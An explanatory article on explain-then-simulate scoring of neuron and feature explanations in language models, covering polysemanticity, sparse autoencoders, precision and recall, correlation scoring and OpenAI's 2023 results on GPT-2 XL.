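# Explain-then-simulate scoring of natural-language explanations of neurons and features

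## Neurons, features and why their explanations need a test

In explain-then-simulate scoring, one language model writes a short description of what activates a small part of another model, either a neuron or a feature. A further model then tests the description by using it to try to predict that activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). It belongs to interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks.

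### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward layer, a type of layer that processes each token's vector separately. The neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation at that token. It determines how much of a second learned vector the neuron adds to the layer's output.

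Here is a short sentence with illustrative activations for a neuron that responds to talk of community:

| Token | the | sense | of | together | ness | in | our | town | is | strong | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Togetherness" takes up two tokens, and the activation peaks on the second, where the word is complete. "Our town" produces a weaker response. In models that generate text from left to right, a neuron's activation at each token depends on that token and everything before it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues therefore compute three values per neuron for the sentence "I love dogs" in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020): one for "I", one for "I love" and one for the whole sentence. The same word can make a neuron fire (push its activation above zero) in one sentence and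 leave it at zero in another.

A neuron is a function from text to numbers, and an explanation summarizes that function in a phrase. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the goal as an approximation of the function that a human can understand. A good explanation distinguishes inputs that produce a high activation from those that do not.

### Why one neuron can have several meanings

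Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single phrase fits them. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They ruled out a subtle property common to all three by generating images to excite the neuron, which showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model studied at the AI company Anthropic. It fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server).

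The usual account of this is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked this out on very small networks. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours and two neurons. If red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), the colours are three arrows at equal angles in a plane. The first neuron has the value 1 for pure red and −1/2 for both pure green and pure blue, so no single colour describes it. Different mixtures of colours can also give the same pair of values. A dark red of strength 1/3 gives (1/3, 0), and so does full red mixed with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. This confusion goes away if no more than two of the colours occur together. Text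 plausibly meets a condition of this sort, since a passage in Korean is rarely also a passage in Arabic.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has more than one meaning, though. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the next token is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise could be any of three, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, there are always two possible tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

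Partly for this reason, they gave up on building models whose neurons are clean from the start. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, have since had more success with that approach, at least at toy scale. They trained a five-layer model on simple stories and limited how many neurons in each wide layer could be active at once. Its neurons scored 43% better on an automated test of explanations than those of an ordinary model with the same loss.

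### Sparse autoencoders and their features

The more common remedy leaves the model alone and tries to separate the meanings afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a few active items out of a long list. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes the state vector x and computes

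c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M is a learned matrix and b a learned vector. It then rebuilds the state as x̂ = Mᵀc, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the entries of c, with α setting how heavily, and it pushes most entries to zero at any given token. Each entry of c is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. A feature thus has one number per token, just as a neuron does, and any method for explaining neurons carries over to features unchanged. ("Unit" will serve as the word for either.)

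Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of their one-layer model into 4,096 features in this way. One author then rated a sample of neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

Features do not perfectly replace the state they come from. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted the features' reconstruction for the real state in one layer of the small model Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Neurons also remain useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that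 neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes. Their features score better than neurons on standard interpretability tests, but many of them turn out to be "neurons in disguise". Researchers still have to establish what each unit responds to, whether they use neurons or features.

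### Naming a unit from its top texts

The traditional way to explain a unit is to run a large collection of text through the model, sort the passages by how strongly they activate the unit, read the top few and name whatever they have in common. Geva and colleagues did this for 160 neurons of a 16-layer language model. Graduate students in language processing read the top 25 passages for each neuron and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, with at least one for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. Some patterns were shallow ("ends with 'substitutes'") and others were about meaning (television shows, or membership of a group).

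In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give good reason to distrust this apparent success. They sorted sentences from several sources by how strongly each activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. The top questions from the website Quora asked what songs by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash mean. The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people pulling business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets. Anyone who had looked at just one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a quite specific name.

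Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. They also read top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of those sets, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. This weakens the case for naming neurons from their top texts, because a pattern in ten top sentences is about as likely for a random direction as for a neuron. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), and the effect may be stronger in BERT than in other models, because the paper attributes it partly to how BERT groups similar sentences together and separates sentences from different sources.

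Top texts also mislead even within one collection. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when a reader sees only the strongest examples, and that the other meanings appear at weaker activations. Inspecting neurons by hand is also laborious. Geva's students worked through 160 neurons, about one in 400 of those in their model. OpenAI gave this labour as a motive for automating the work, since manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

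### Precision and recall

A plausible name for a unit can still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) discusses a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI text generator, for which GPT-4 had proposed the name "days of the week". The neuron fires, as expected, in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not in one about doing something every Thursday. It also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day of the week. The paper's audit found similar problems with other explanations.

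Two ratios keep these errors apart. Precision is the share of the texts fitting the explanation that activate the unit. Recall is the share of the texts activating the unit that fit the explanation. Say a tester collects 10 texts that fit and finds that 6 of them activate the unit, while 12 texts in the whole test set activate it. Then

precision = 6/10 = 0.60

recall = 6/12 = 0.50.

The four texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit lower the precision, and the six that activate it without fitting lower the recall. Both definitions treat the explanation as a predictor of the unit. Someone who thinks of the unit as a detector for the concept will swap the two terms, which regularly causes confusion in this literature.

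Oikarinen and colleagues use an imaginary neuron that fires on pets to show what each ratio misses. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Proposed name | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A name that is too narrow can have perfect precision, and one that is too broad can have perfect recall. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that asking people whether a name fits the inputs that activate a unit most strongly measures only recall, so an overly broad name such as "animal" can get a perfect score. To estimate precision, a tester has to gather texts that fit the name, whether or not the unit fires on them. The traditional practice of naming units from their top texts never includes this step.

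Both errors also occur with real features, including some of the best-behaved ones. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature they named "Arabic script", a convenient case because a program can recognise the script from its character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the name has a recall of 0.81. Its precision is below 1 because the feature often doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". A different feature fires in exactly those places. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes but not on those in "I'll" and "don't", for which the autoencoder has separate features. These names are roughly right, and the accurate versions would be clumsy ("Arabic script, except for certain prefixes").

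The figures also depend on choices that a tester can easily overlook. One is the activation level at which a unit counts as active. Only 25% of tokens are Arabic where the Arabic feature is barely active, but 98% are at activations above 5. Another is what the explanation covers. Huang and colleagues point out that the English phrase "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 are included. The phrase "the year before 2002" also refers to a year in that range, but a neuron that responds to digits might well treat it differently. No tester can run every text that fits an explanation, so each measured precision is relative to a finite sample of those texts.

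Bills and colleagues proposed treating a written explanation as a prediction of the unit's activation at each token and scoring it against the real activations. If a language model makes the predictions, the scoring can extend to every neuron in a network.

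## How an explanation is written, simulated and scored

The procedure uses three models. The subject model contains the unit, the explainer writes the explanation, and the simulator predicts the unit's activations from the explanation alone. Bills and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the subject model and GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Other groups have since used different models and prompts, but have mostly kept the three steps of explaining, simulating and scoring.

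### Writing the explanation

The explainer works from texts annotated with the neuron's activations, without access to its weights, so the choice of texts matters a great deal. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, it then took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token, so an excerpt with one very strong activation ranks above one with a dozen moderately strong activations.

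*Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), instead gives 50,000 texts, with the top 20 going to the explainer. Five excerpts is more plausible for a single prompt. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI's format takes four times as many tokens as the plain text, so 20 excerpts would need about 5,100 tokens, and most of the models they worked with could accept only about 4,100.

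Raw activations are awkward numbers, and their size varies from neuron to neuron. OpenAI therefore rescales them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The highest activation in the excerpts shown becomes 10, and the rest shrink or grow in proportion and round down. Take again the sentence about togetherness in our town, and suppose that its peak of 2 is the highest activation in all five excerpts:

| Token | Activation | In the explainer's prompt | In the simulator's prompt |
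|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| together | 1 | 5 | unknown |
| ness | 2 | 10 | unknown |
| in | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| our | 0.23 | 1 | unknown |
| town | 0.5 | 2 | unknown |

Each neuron has its own scale, so a 10 for one neuron may be a much weaker activation than a 10 for another. Very weak activations and negative ones both become 0. Dropping the negative ones loses little in GPT-2, whose neurons hardly go below zero, but in some newer models a neuron can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore explain the two directions separately for each neuron of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a project of the research lab Transluce. One of these neurons has some of its highest activations on phrases like "east coast" and some of its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

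The explainer's prompt starts with brief instructions that describe a neuron as looking for one particular thing in a short document and request a one-sentence summary of that thing, without a list of example words. A few worked examples follow, each with its activations and a finished explanation. The new neuron's excerpts come next, and each line contains a token, a tab and the token's rescaled activation. The prompt ends with "this neuron activates for", and GPT-4 completes the sentence in at most 60 tokens. The instructions are written for neurons with a single meaning, so for a polysemantic neuron the explainer has to pick one of the meanings or find a phrase vague enough to cover them all.

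The explainer is shown the most strongly activating texts, even though they can be very misleading, mainly because this worked better. Atkinson and Feucht note that OpenAI got better explanations from these texts than from random ones. A random excerpt usually contains few activations or none, which leaves little to explain. Choi and colleagues also use top texts, because these have often proved useful in earlier work. But they acknowledge that some of the model behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the top range, and that their descriptions might not cover texts with those weaker activations.

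The layout of the prompt matters less than one might expect, at least for a capable explainer. Lee and colleagues thought OpenAI's layout, which puts a number after every token, was hard to follow, so they tried four simpler ones. The most successful one gave the explainer the plain excerpt, then a list of the tokens with the highest activations (roughly the top tenth). Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the simple layout averaged 4.31 and OpenAI's 3.49. With GPT-4, the averages were 4.40 and 4.37, too close to show which was better.

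Choi and colleagues also dropped the numbers and put double braces around the strongly activating tokens. They found that one worked example helped more than several. But OpenAI's layout is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their explanations, offers a version called *np_token-act-pair-logits*. Since May 2025, this version has also given the explainer the output tokens that the unit promotes most, and an instruction to leave out filler such as "phrases related to". Information about outputs may well improve the description of what a unit does, but including it does not directly raise a score based on when the unit activates.

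### Predicting the activations

The simulator's prompt resembles the explainer's, but the task is reversed. It contains worked examples that pair an explanation with activations, and a note that most activations will be 0. The new explanation follows, and then a text that the explainer was not given. The simulator predicts how active the unit is at each token of that text, on the same scale from 0 to 10.

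One could simply ask the simulator for a number. OpenAI instead uses the probabilities that the simulator assigns to all the possible numbers, and takes their weighted average as the prediction. If the simulator gives probability 0.7 to the answer 0, 0.2 to the answer 5 and 0.1 to the answer 10, the predicted activation is

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0.

The most likely answer here is 0. Using only that answer would give this token the same value as one where the simulator assigns all its probability to 0, whereas the average gives the two tokens different values.

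The simulator usually gives some probability to answers that are not numbers. OpenAI takes the 15 most likely next tokens, keeps only the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the simulator gives 0.56 to "0", 0.16 to "5", 0.08 to "10" and the remaining 0.2 to various words. Dividing the three numbers' probabilities by 0.8 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again, so the prediction is still 2.0.

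There are two ways to collect these probabilities. In the token-by-token version, the simulator gets a separate prompt for every token. Each prompt contains the text up to and including that token, and the simulator predicts that token's activation. This is simple but slow, since an excerpt of 64 tokens takes 64 prompts.

The all-at-once version simulates the activations for the whole excerpt with one prompt. When a language model processes a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token at every position, although generating text requires only the probabilities at the end. OpenAI writes out the whole excerpt with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, as in the last column of the table above. At each "unknown", the program looks up the probability of each number from 0 to 10 in that place, so the simulator doesn't need to generate any text. In the worked examples,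 the activations are hidden up to some point in the text and visible from there on, which makes a number a plausible continuation even after a long run of unknowns.

In both versions, the prediction for a token depends only on that token and the text before it, as does the unit's actual activation. The simulator isn't given the unit's true activations on the scoring text in either version, so it cannot use the unit's firing on one "Wednesday" to predict that it will fire on the next.

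Both versions need access to the simulator's token probabilities, and companies often don't provide it. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as their simulator for this reason and fell back on the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Choi and colleagues say that the requirement rules out most proprietary models. (They also found the all-at-once method too slow for their purposes and trained a small simulator of their own.)

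A cruder variant doesn't use probabilities. The simulator receives the full text, then copies it out with a predicted activation after each token. Each prediction is a single whole number rather than an average over possible answers, and it can depend on the numbers already written. The simulator also has the end of the text available when it predicts the beginning, whereas the unit's activation at a token never depends on later tokens. If the simulator makes a copying mistake, the program sets every prediction for that text to 0, so a low score can result from a copying mistake as easily as from a bad explanation.

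### Turning predictions into a score

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true and the predicted activations. Write aᵢ for the true activation at token i, pᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages over all tokens. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ).

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and around 0 if the two have no linear relation. It can also be negative. For a text of five tokens with true activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and predictions 0, 1, 9, 0, 0, both averages are 2, and the working is as follows:

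| Token | a | p | a − 2 | p − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The products add up to 52. The squares of the fourth column add up to 48 and those of the fifth to 62, so r = 52 / √(48 × 62) ≈ 0.95. Most of the total comes from the one strong activation on the third token, and missing the weak one on the fifth lowers r only slightly.

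The true activations in this calculation are raw, while the predictions are on the 0-to-10 scale. This mismatch doesn't affect the score, because multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves a correlation unchanged (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). OpenAI does have a calibration step that converts predictions into the unit's own scale with a straight-line formula, but the score is the same with or without it, provided the line slopes upwards. A conversion that stretches high predictions more than low ones will generally change the correlation. Calibration matters for ablation scoring, where researchers replace the real activations in the running model with the predicted ones.

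OpenAI pools the tokens of all the scoring texts into one long list before computing r. Averaging a separate correlation for each text would give a different result, and often no result. If the unit never fires in a text, the true activations are all 0, so the numerator and denominator of r are both 0 and the correlation is undefined. With pooling, such texts still affect the score. In the example, adding a second text of five tokens on which the unit never fires gives a pooled score of about 0.96 if the simulator correctly predicts 0 for all five, and about 0.62 if it wrongly predicts 9 for one of them.

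### Choosing the texts to score on

The correlation depends on the texts used to compute it, and OpenAI reports scores on two kinds of sample. Random-only scoring uses excerpts drawn at random. Top-and-random scoring mixes random excerpts with some of those that activate the unit most strongly.

Random-only scoring has the more natural interpretation, because it measures how well an explanation predicts the unit in ordinary text. But most units are rarely active, as Atkinson and Feucht point out, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000, scattered evenly through the training data, there is about a 97% chance that it is silent on all 320 tokens in five random 64-token excerpts, which leaves the score undefined. Even with a much larger sample, the score can depend on a few tokens.

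Adding top texts guarantees that there is something to predict. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason to include them. Polysemantic neurons may have no simple explanation, but it still seems worth knowing how well the method would do if that problem were solved. Scoring on top texts roughly approximates that case, since those texts often share one meaning.

The random texts are included to penalise explanations that are too broad. According to Choi and colleagues, a simulator given a precise description should predict high activations on the top texts and low ones on the random texts. Given an explanation like "common English words", it would predict high activations on both, which would lower the score just as the false 9 did in the example.

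Random excerpts don't reliably expose an explanation that is too broad. The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, but a few random excerpts may well not contain the word, so nothing in the scoring set would count against the explanation.

OpenAI and Transluce use different texts and different mixes of top and random ones, so their scores are not directly comparable. The top-and-random sets in OpenAI's release contain five top texts and five random ones for each neuron. Choi and colleagues at Transluce say they follow OpenAI, but they use twenty top texts and five random ones. Half of OpenAI's texts are random, compared with a fifth of Transluce's, so false predictions on random texts will tend to lower an explanation's score more under OpenAI's mix. Unlike OpenAI, Transluce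 uses chat conversations as well as web pages, because its subject model is a chat model, and it puts the opening of a Llama chat before each web text.

Scoring texts also have to be new to the explainer. Otherwise, an explanation that merely listed the words in the explainer's five excerpts would score very well. Choi and colleagues split their collection into three equal parts, giving the explainer top texts from one part and taking the scoring texts from the others. The scoring texts are still selected in the same way from the same kinds of sources, so they test whether an explanation carries over to similar strong examples more than whether it holds in general.

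### What a single score mixes together

A neuron may score only 0.1 because the explanation is wrong, because the explanation is right but too hard for the simulator to apply, or because what the neuron does can't be described in a sentence. Telling these cases apart requires comparisons in which only one thing changes.

The quality of the explanation is the easiest factor to isolate, by scoring several explanations of the same unit with the same simulator. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for one Llama neuron. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, a description about the capital letters A and B scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Someone who had only the first explanation could easily have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable. This is one case, and Choi and colleagues may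 have picked it because it is striking, but it shows how much a score can depend on which explanation the explainer happens to produce.

Lee and colleagues made the same sort of comparison across many randomly chosen neurons of GPT-2 XL. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, their simple prompt layout raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the two layouts again scored about the same (0.124 and 0.121). So better explanations do raise scores, but on typical neurons the improvement was small compared with the remaining gap to 1. Bills and colleagues also found that more capable explainers got higher average scores, and that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those people wrote.

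Chen isolated the effect of the simulator by keeping the explanations and texts fixed and changing the model that makes the predictions. The test used features of GPT-2 small and windows cut from ordinary web text. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, reached an average correlation of 0.33. An open model with 8 billion parameters, using OpenAI's method of reading out predictions, reached 0.19. Because the explanations were the same, the difference reflects the simulators. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found that simulators improved with size but still did worse than people at the same task, which suggests that some good explanations scored too low even with GPT-4 as the simulator.

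Choi and colleagues found a clear case of a simulator failing a correct explanation. Some Llama neurons respond to control markers, such as the one for the start of a text. The simulator was also a Llama model with the same vocabulary, and at first it could not score any description that mentioned such a marker, so the most accurate description of one of these neurons would have scored badly. They had to add four new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary to stand for the markers.

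An explanation could in principle also score too high, if it contains hints that help the simulator predict activations but mean nothing to a person. That would defeat the purpose of writing it in English. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI checked for this and found that people also tended to prefer the higher-scoring explanations. This makes it unlikely that such hints explain high scores in general, though it doesn't rule out occasional cases.

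The hardest thing to measure is how well any short explanation could describe a unit, because nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare with. A high score shows that a short explanation works for one unit on one set of texts, but a low score may only mean that no explainer has yet produced a better one. Lee and colleagues think low scores in GPT-2 XL arise both because some neurons have no simple function and because the method sometimes fails to find one that exists. OpenAI's "neuron puzzles" avoid this problem by using invented activation patterns, each made to fit a known explanation, so a wrong answer must be the explainer's error. There are only 19 puzzles. When Lee and colleagues used them to compare prompt layouts, the simple layout produced explanations closer to the known ones than OpenAI's layout did, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

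Researchers can also change the limit of a single sentence written in one pass. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's activity into separate components and repeatedly revises the explanations based on the activations. On three open models, its explanations reached higher correlations than those from single-pass methods. Some of the apparent difficulty of describing neurons is therefore probably due to the format.

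Published scores that are compared with each other usually differ in several of these ways at once. Lee and colleagues took a sample of neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 and explained the same neurons again with GPT-4 and OpenAI's own prompt. The new explanations scored 0.23 on average. Their simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's explanations had gone through extra rounds of refinement. A group of neurons chosen for high scores will also include some whose first scores were high by chance.

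## OpenAI's 2023 results for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and simulated the activations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. It released the explanations with the true and simulated activations, so anyone can recompute the scores. Chen did so for a sample of 400 neurons and reproduced the published score for every one. The average score in the sample was 0.160.

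### How low the scores were

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in the true activations that the predictions capture, after the best possible rescaling. A score of 0.16 therefore corresponds to less than 3% of the variation on the scoring texts, and a score of 0.8 to 64%. Very few neurons came near the higher figure:

| Score | Neurons at or above it | Share of all neurons | Source |
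|---|---|---|---|
| 0.718 | about 4,600 | 1.5% | Atkinson and Feucht |
| 0.8 | about 1,700 | 0.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| 0.8 | over 1,000 | over 0.3% | OpenAI |

The two counts at 0.8 don't strictly conflict, because 1,700 is over 1,000. Later accounts made them look further apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* dropped the word "over", and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) presents the loose lower bound as an estimate, "approximately 1,000 (0.33%)". The counts might also come from different versions of the scores, since OpenAI revised some explanations. The higher figure is probably better, because Huang and colleagues needed a list of these neurons to sample from them at random. Even 1,700 is only about one neuron in 180. When Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these explanations on new sentences, precision averaged only 0.64 and recall 0.50.

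These scores come from top-and-random sets. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were even lower on random texts alone. Polysemantic neurons would produce a gap like this, but so would the rarity of activations in random excerpts, where a couple of badly predicted tokens can ruin a score. The gap doesn't show which matters more.

Scores also fell from the early layers to the later ones. This trend seems to extend beyond GPT-2 XL and simulation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar decline for SASC ("Summarize and Score"), a method that scores explanations by generating new text from them, when its developers applied it to BERT. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes the same trend in the sparse autoencoder features of Cunningham and colleagues. Units in later layers may respond to more complicated patterns, or they may be easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the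 text that activates them.

The explanations are often vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of them. A few common concepts cover about 80,000 explanations, including numbers (13% of the total), verbs (9%) and locations (4%). Others name a general concept and then a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether a neuron with this explanation should fire on a question mark, so two simulators could reasonably make different predictions from the same explanation.

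OpenAI describes most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations as not very interesting, and reports finding many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand.

### Comparison with a token lookup table

OpenAI also compared the explanations with a much cruder predictor, a table of the neuron's average activation on each token. The table is used to predict activations on a new text from each token alone, without the surrounding text. If an explanation predicts no better than this table, its score gives no evidence that it captures anything about context.

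Take a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't", much like one that Bills and colleagues came across. Suppose that "stop" occurs four times in a sample of 100 tokens. Twice it follows "don't" and the activation is 8, and the neuron is silent everywhere else. The table's entry for "stop" is then (8 + 8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4. Predicting 4 for each "stop" and 0 for every other token gives

r = 61.44 / √(125.44 × 61.44) ≈ 0.70.

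This is a high score for GPT-2 XL, even though half of the predicted activations are false. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would also score 0.70 if the simulator treated all four occurrences alike. An explanation has to mention "don't", or something close to it, to score higher than the table.

OpenAI included a further baseline, in which GPT-4 explained the top entries of the lookup table instead of the top excerpts (Atkinson and Feucht). The difference in score between the table and this explanation reflects what is lost by condensing a long list of numbers into a phrase and having a model apply it. The difference between this explanation and one based on the top excerpts reflects what GPT-4 gains by reading the tokens in context.

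One member of the team also found many non-trivial neurons by comparing them with token baselines, including some that respond to similes. A lookup table would presumably predict those neurons' activations poorly, because words such as "like" and "as" have many other uses.

### Weak explanations

A low score can be due to the neuron, the explanation or the simulator. It can also be due to the texts, if they are too few or too similar to reveal what the neuron does. OpenAI's experiments varied several of these factors, but isolated some better than others.

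The explainer was clearly part of the problem. Average scores rose only slowly with its size, and contractors whom OpenAI paid to write explanations did better than GPT-4, so better explanations were possible for at least some neurons.

The contractors' explanations don't set an upper limit on how well a neuron can be explained, however. Someone who works from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can be misled by them just as GPT-4 can, as the annotators of BERT's neuron 221 were. If human explanations are only a little better than GPT-4's, the neuron may be hard to describe, or the people may have had the same inadequate evidence.

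### Revision with counterexamples

OpenAI reports that revising explanations raised their scores. GPT-4 first generates possible counterexamples to its own explanation. These are run through the subject model to get the neuron's real activations, and GPT-4 uses the results to revise the explanation.

The "stop" neuron shows why it might help. If every excerpt in the explainer's prompt contains "don't stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" fits all of them. A sentence like "the bus will stop here" shows that this explanation is too broad, because the explanation predicts an activation but the neuron doesn't fire. The top-activating texts can't show this, since the neuron fires strongly in all of them.

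It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new evidence, because revision also gives GPT-4 a second attempt at the explanation, which might do better even without counterexamples. The score may also understate the benefit, because the five random excerpts in a scoring set are unlikely to mention a bus stopping. The improvement therefore suggests that the original texts were too narrow, but weak initial explanations could also account for some of it.

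OpenAI wanted to go further and have models form and test hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would. MAIA (2024), an agent for studying image models, works roughly this way. It can generate or edit images, look at the activations they produce and use the results to plan its next experiment. Atkinson and Feucht see this as an advantage over OpenAI's procedure, because experiments can lead to explanations that a fixed set of examples would miss.

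### Neuron puzzles

OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles have invented activations and known answers, so polysemanticity can't be the reason for a wrong explanation. A person also attempted the puzzles, which gives some idea of whether the examples contain enough information to find the answer.

SASC's developers ran a similar test with units built to respond to texts close in meaning to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". According to Atkinson and Feucht, SASC recovered 88% of the known explanations, and about 67% when its developers restricted the example texts or added a lot of noise to the units. This suggests that language models can usually find a simple explanation when there is one. But as Atkinson and Feucht point out, the example texts came from the same dataset as the phrases, which probably made the task easier. SASC is also a different method from OpenAI's, and real neurons may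 follow much less tidy rules.

Although puzzles can show that an explainer makes mistakes on easy cases, they can't be used to estimate what share of GPT-2 XL's neurons have a simple explanation that GPT-4 missed.

### Weak simulators

Even the best simulators did worse than people, which lowers the scores of good explanations, but probably not enough to account for most of the low scores. When Chen gave GPT-4's explanations and the same texts for the 400 sampled neurons to Jev, the commercial model that chooses from fixed answers, the average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197. Most of the improvement came from judging which texts would activate the neuron more, rather than from picking out the right tokens within a text.

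Jev is only one alternative, and a much better simulator might do more, but no simulator can recover information that the explanation leaves out. The experiments with simulators and explainers would be easier to interpret if both performed about as well as they could, because the remaining errors would have to come from the neurons or the texts.

### Larger subject models and different neurons

Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject model gets larger. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, which would fit the decline in scores across GPT-2 XL's layers. The drop with model size is discouraging for a method meant for the largest models. Explainers would have to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, and scores rose only slowly as explainers got larger.

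OpenAI also trained subject models with different activation functions (the function a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) and got higher explanation scores. This is direct evidence that some low scores come from the neurons themselves. However, changing the activation function doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

### Searching for better directions

Researchers can search an existing model for combinations of neurons that are easier to explain than any single neuron. The vector aₜ contains all 6,400 activations in a layer at token t. A direction is a vector v of 6,400 weights, and its activation at that token is the weighted sum v · aₜ. A single neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0.

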